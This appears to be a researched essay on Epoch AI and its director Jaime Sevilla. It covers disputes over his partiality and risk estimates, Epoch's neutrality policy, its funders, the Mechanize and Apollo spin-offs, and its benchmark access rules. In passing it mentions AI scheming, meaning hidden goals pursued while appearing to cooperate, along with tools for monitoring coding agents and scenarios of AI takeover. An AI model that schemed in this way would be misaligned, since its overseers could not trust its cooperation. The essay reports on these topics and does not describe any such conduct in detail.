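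His low estimate of violent takeover matters because it affects how much danger his parents face. If most of his 15% consists of people slowly losing influence over generations, his parents would enjoy the benefits and later people would bear most of the harm. If much of it consists of AI systems killing people soon after they become powerful, his parents are in danger too. A forum commenter called Sevilla "woefully miscalibrated" about what was best for the people he loves, and said that preventing superintelligence for at least a few years should be a far bigger priority. The commenter argued from Sevilla's own values but disagreed with him about the facts. Michael conceded that accelerating could make selfish sense at a risk of catastrophe below about 25%, if it improved one's chance of living forever, but he found it appalling to gamble with everyone else's lives for that.

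### The charge of selfishness

Sevilla had written on X, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI". On the EA Forum, he answered that wanting faster AI for the people close to him was different from working at Epoch for selfish reasons. He said he'd had opportunities to join major AI labs but had stayed because he thought Epoch's work did more good. He was also frustrated at being expected to pretend he didn't put the people he loves first. Someone replied that nobody wanted him to pretend. They were disappointed that he held those values at all, since impartial concern for everyone's welfare is a core value for many effective altruists.

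Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the movement, doubted that many effective altruists hold such a strict value. He wrote that most of them think people are excessively partial, but he couldn't recall anyone advocating full impartiality. Another commenter quoted 80,000 Hours, whose definition of effective altruism includes giving everyone's interests equal weight "no matter where or when they live". That definition is stricter than the practice Kaufman described, but he was probably right about how members live, and few of them would expect a colleague to care as much about a stranger as about his mother.

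A forum user called Jason moved the argument from private values to professional duty. In Jason's example, a politician may favour his own mother at home but should give her no extra weight when voting on a law. Jason suggested that work on AI might carry a similar duty of impartiality, because it arguably imposes serious risks on people who have not consented to them.

Another user, TFD, replied that Epoch could hardly do anything to benefit Sevilla's relatives in particular, and that they would gain only if AI went well for people generally. TFD compared him to a politician who says she entered politics to make a better world for her children, which few voters would regard as a conflict of interest. TFD read Sevilla's remark as a preference for existing people over people who might exist later, and thought effective altruists could hold that position. Someone else objected that Sevilla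 had repeatedly said he meant his literal friends and family, and was prepared to trade other people's welfare against theirs.

Jason then clarified that the problem can arise even when relatives aren't the only ones who benefit, because groups differ in how much risk they should rationally accept. People over about 50 or 55 might reasonably want AI sooner, even at somewhat greater risk, since they have less time to wait. Someone who gives that group extra weight because his parents belong to it is still being partial. Jason saw the same problem in a parent of young children who gives too little weight to what older people stand to gain. TFD found this too clever and doubted that slightly favouring one age group could be what had upset everyone.

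Jason's refined version is better than TFD acknowledged, but it would apply to nearly everybody who works on AI, since nearly everybody has older relatives. It also depends on there being a decision at Epoch that Sevilla's preference might have influenced. The most plausible examples are choices about work like FrontierMath, where he had said that Epoch would accept some acceleration in return for evidence. Nobody in the discussion showed that his family's interests had affected such a choice.

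TFD concluded that Sevilla had broken no norm and was simply wrong about AI. Another commenter thought nobody would have complained about him loving his family if he had been more worried about AI risk. That seems right, since people who campaign to slow AI down often say they are doing it for their children, and critics rarely call this selfish.

### Whether existential risk motivates him

Michael's post also listed Epoch among the organisations he had wrongly believed to be about reducing existential risk. He felt bad about singling out Sevilla, whom he considered unusually open, and suspected that several other organisations privately held similar views. Nanda objected that Michael conflated factual and moral disagreements. As he understood it, Sevilla was sincerely motivated by reducing existential risk, "though not 100% motivated by it", and disagreed with people like Michael about which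 risks were likely and how to reduce them. Nanda was much less sure that the founders of Mechanize cared.

A critic in the thread replied that Sevilla thought his work was good mainly for other reasons and would continue even if it slightly increased existential risk. The critic cited another of Sevilla's April posts, in which he refused to endanger his family, himself and "the current generation" just to make a terrible long-term outcome from AI slightly less likely. Sevilla had added that it should not be his place to make such a decision unilaterally. The critic considered the post as clear a rejection of concern about existential risk as one could find.

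Nanda called that a strawman, because people can value several things at once. He asked how large a reduction in existential risk would persuade someone to commit suicide. Hardly anyone would do it for a reduction of one in a million, and nobody would infer that they don't care about the risk. The analogy works against the critic's strongest wording, that Sevilla thought existential risk unimportant relative to almost any other issue. It works less well for the hundred-year hypothetical, in which Sevilla turned down a reduction of 14 percentage points.

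Another participant found the start of the X thread and argued that the critic had oversimplified. Sevilla had named concentration of power and gradual disempowerment as concerns, and some people in the community count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk. The participant had reservations about Epoch and wished it would do more work that clearly reduced risk, but would have bet money that Sevilla would say he cared if asked.

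The critic then defended a narrower claim, that existential risk was not among Sevilla's *primary* motivations. The critic read Nanda's phrase "not 100%" as implying that existential risk made up perhaps 30 to 70% of Sevilla's motivations, and thought this untrue. The critic also proposed assuming by default that nobody is motivated by reducing existential risk unless they directly say so.

Someone else thought it was slightly confused to rank his motives. They suggested that Sevilla might simply believe it is good for people to be better informed about something as important as AI, without deriving this from any final goal. They compared him to a donor who gives cash to very poor people because empowering them seems good, and who cares about welfare even without working out exactly how the money will increase it.

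Nanda replied that a well-informed public generally reduces risk, and that raising the probability of AI going well was part of why Sevilla did the work. He also said that Sevilla believed existential risk was at least 15%, but Sevilla's 15% covered every way AI might turn out net bad for humans, not only existential risk.

Sevilla's January comment nearly passes the critic's test. He said directly that getting evidence and clarity about AI and its risks was still a large motivation for him. But wanting to understand a risk is not quite the same as wanting to reduce it, and he also said he would accept some extra risk to get benefits earlier. Nanda's description of a sincere but partial motive fits the comment, though the critic was right that Sevilla didn't present reducing existential risk as his main purpose.

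## The June 2025 essay on Epoch's mission and neutrality

On 5 June 2025, seven weeks after the Mechanize launch, Epoch AI published "What is Epoch?", Sevilla's answer to a question he said people often asked him. He wrote it as Epoch's director, whereas in April he had mostly spoken for himself. The essay set out a policy of institutional neutrality, under which Epoch as an organisation takes no position on whether advancing AI is good or on what governments should do about it.

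### Why inform everyone

Sevilla argues that if people collectively know more about AI, they "will make better decisions on average", though he accepts that he will disagree with some of those decisions. He thinks Epoch is needed because a few people close to the technology hold most of the knowledge about it, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Epoch tries to narrow this gap by using open sources to track models, chips and supercomputers, and publishing what it finds. His concern about unequal knowledge fits the worry about concentrated power that he had expressed in April, though he doesn't make the connection in the essay.

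A LessWrong commenter quoted the essay's starting point and doubted it. In the commenter's view, three Epoch staff members had just made a terrible decision even though they should have been far better informed than the average reader. The commenter added that people had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment.

The two sides disagree about whether founding Mechanize was a bad decision, and three bad decisions wouldn't disprove a claim about averages anyway. But the comment does point to a gap in the argument. Information helps people get what they want, so it improves society's decisions only if most of the people using it want good things, or at least keep each other in check. Sevilla doesn't argue that they do. Someone who wants full automation as soon as possible can use a good study of the obstacles to help remove them.

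A partial reply is that AI companies already know a lot of what Epoch publishes about computing power and chips, so publication should help outsiders more than it helps the companies. That reply is much weaker for benchmarks, because no company has a benchmark until Epoch builds it. OpenAI was the only AI company to receive FrontierMath's problems and solutions, which widened the gap in knowledge.

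In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) quotes people who use its work. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, says Epoch's reports often supply numbers for the estimates of AI timelines that guide Coefficient's grants. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used Epoch's index of model capabilities in a forecasting model. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says his company applies a method from a joint project with Epoch to its internal models, and may use it to forecast dangerous capabilities. Epoch chose which answers to print, and Muehlhauser's employer is Epoch's main funder. Still, people with very different jobs and worries seem to rely on the same data. It is much harder to know whether the data improves their decisions.

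### Effects on the pace of AI

Sevilla denies that Epoch is an AI development company but admits that many of its projects may advance the state of the art. His examples are FrontierMath, Epoch's studies of what might stop AI from scaling up, and its research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. He says the staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society and that Epoch is "decidedly neutral" on the question. Epoch will keep taking on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their primary purpose is to advance public understanding.

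Sevilla promises that Epoch will be neutral in two senses: it will report what its data shows regardless of whom that pleases, and it will not take an official side. He explicitly does not promise neutrality in a third sense, having no effect on how fast AI develops. A donor who gave to Epoch after June 2025 believing the money could not speed up AI would have misread him.

The primary-purpose rule concerns only Epoch's motive, so it sets no limit on side effects. A benchmark that gave the public a slightly clearer picture of AI and gave one lab a large boost would pass if Epoch built it to provide the clearer picture. To weigh the two effects, Epoch would have to decide how good or bad faster AI is, and its staff disagree even on whether it is good. Leaving the question out lets them keep working together, but in practice it means giving acceleration no weight when choosing projects. Hardly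 anyone in the dispute thinks that is right, since the critics consider acceleration a serious harm and Sevilla considers it, on balance, a benefit.

### Opinions without an official line

Sevilla also denies that Epoch is a policy think tank. He encourages staff to give their personal opinions, but Epoch makes no official recommendations. His example is a law that regulates only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would cover and point out that lawmakers will have to raise the threshold over time to keep that number small, but Epoch would not say whether they should pass the law.

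Epoch has kept this policy, at least in its public statements. On its funders page, it says it does no lobbying and repeats that it is neutral on AI progress. In *Making sense of AI*, its current account of its mission, it promises to study "facts without an agenda" and says it wants to help anyone working towards positive outcomes from AI, "from governments to entrepreneurs". Mechanize's founders would presumably count themselves among the entrepreneurs. The older team page had named policymakers, scientists and institutions.

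Epoch staff publish their opinions in Gradient Updates, a newsletter that had 40 issues in 2025. One issue, summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), argues that people who expect AI to deliver nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft rarely analyse how hard these are to build. The summary ends with a note that Gradient Updates give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch's. In April 2025, forum users attributed Sevilla's own posts to Epoch within a day, so some readers will probably miss the note.

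It is harder to be neutral when choosing what to study. An organisation can accurately answer every question it asks and still give people a lopsided picture by leaving other questions out. Sevilla acknowledges that Epoch has "an opinionated view" of which questions matter, and in January 2025 he had said that management had decided against public work on measuring risk. By 2026 Epoch was at least publishing data relevant to risk. After Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations were disclosing. They disclosed about 1,500 in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Epoch had also listed the automation of AI research, one of the developments its critics fear most, among the topics it planned to investigate that year.

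A director who favours faster AI could influence these choices without anyone falsifying a number, and the primary-purpose rule leaves managers to judge the purpose of their own projects. Sevilla's openness about his views helps outsiders look for such a bias. A board could also restrain him. Epoch left its fiscal sponsor in early 2025 and became an independent nonprofit with a board of four. Two of the members work for Epoch. They are Sevilla, whom the board supervises, and María de la Lama, the head of operations. The other two are Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who is known for her forecasts of AI timelines at Open Philanthropy.

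Epoch's advisers include people much more worried about AI than Sevilla. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, as a research adviser and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as a strategy adviser. Sevilla still runs Epoch, now as chief executive, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*.

### Money from AI companies

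Sevilla writes that before Epoch accepts a paid project, it asks whether the work will deepen its understanding of AI, whether the partner makes important decisions about AI (especially in government), whether Epoch can publish the results and learn from the partner, and whether the price is right. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it puts the profits into public research. It makes exceptions to the publication criterion, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Since the essay, Epoch has added a question about whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

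Critics could object that Epoch has reason not to upset the companies that pay it, which have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch extrapolated the growth of computing power, electricity and training data, and concluded that AI companies could probably overcome each of the bottlenecks it examined. The finding may still be correct, but it suits a company that is spending heavily on larger models.

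Donors provide most of Epoch's money. It raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, and its disclosed donations for that year total almost $10 million. If both figures were counted the same way, paid work brought in only a few hundred thousand dollars. That looks low for 13 commissioned projects at consultants' prices, so some of the money probably belongs to other years. Either way, Epoch depends far more on Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety, than on any AI company. Critics who suspect that AI companies' money distorts Epoch's findings would have to explain why the smaller source matters more.

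Epoch's published results are better evidence than its accounts. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The correction was embarrassing for Epoch and cast doubt on scores that AI companies had earned on the old version. A few weeks later Epoch launched EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported little evidence that they do. Epoch would have had little reason to publish either result if it had been anxious to flatter its clients.

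Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. These investments are meant to pay off when AI grows quickly, which is when Epoch expects its work to matter most. The hedge is reasonable, but it also gives Epoch a financial interest in the AI growth it measures.

### Mechanize, Apollo and the fair price

Sevilla also denies that Epoch is a company incubator. He compares Mechanize with Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's AI safety organisation, which studies scheming, where an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left Epoch to act on very different beliefs about AI, and Sevilla considers it natural for staff to outgrow the organisation in either direction. He is glad to employ people who disagree about AI as long as their work serves Epoch's mission, and to part ways when it no longer does.

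The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks Epoch exists to launch capabilities companies. It won't satisfy critics who care about Epoch's total effect, because Apollo's work doesn't offset Mechanize's.

Apollo's business has since become more like that of Mechanize, which sells environments for training AI coding agents. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It had raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring coding agents, and planned to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them.

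The two departures also raise the question of what founders owe the nonprofit they leave. Sevilla says that when staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price" while giving priority to its mission. He doesn't say how Epoch would set that price or whether it would publish the deal. These details matter because if a nonprofit charges too little for its work, its donors are in effect subsidizing former employees.

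Apollo followed a more demanding procedure when it moved from a nonprofit to a company. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo says it had told its philanthropic funders about the possible change and had discussed it publicly since 2023. Epoch could have addressed much of the suspicion about Mechanize by publishing a similar account of any sale or stating that there had been none.

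### The benchmark promises and what followed

Epoch made its most specific promises about benchmarks, because FrontierMath had caused it the most trouble. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public.

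In June, Sevilla added that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing a benchmark or by offering access to any company for a fee. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had made people less confident in its models' FrontierMath scores.

OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems that Epoch finished in 2025, so the new ownership rule didn't apply to it. Epoch made two of the problems public, gave OpenAI exclusive access to 28 with their solutions, and kept 20 to itself. This split allows a rough check for cheating, since a model that had trained on OpenAI's share should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 5 of the 28 (18%) compared with 10 of the 20 that OpenAI did not have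 (50%). The samples are small and one set may be harder, but the result gives no sign that access helped.

Epoch released MirrorCode in June 2026 on much more open terms. In this benchmark, an AI must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. It published 22 of the 25 target programs for anyone to use and kept three private for testing. METR helped develop the benchmark and also paid for it. Epoch discloses this funding, and Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, confirms it on METR's side.

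A month later, Epoch AI released FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematical problems. Each has a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to any buyer. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Epoch names Schmidt Sciences as the funder of the pilot. These terms meet the promises on ownership, access and public disclosure, even though OpenAI again had something its rivals lacked, because this time the rivals could buy it too. It is harder for an outsider to check whether Epoch told the contributing mathematicians about its funding in advance, as it had promised.

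Equitable access does nothing to slow AI down, and may speed it up by giving more companies useful material. Verifiers, which are programs that check answers automatically, can also be used as graders in reinforcement learning, like the ones Mechanize builds. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses Epoch's verifiers this way. Even if OpenAI did, Sevilla's primary-purpose rule would allow Epoch to sell them, as long as Epoch had built them mainly to show the public how well AI does mathematics.
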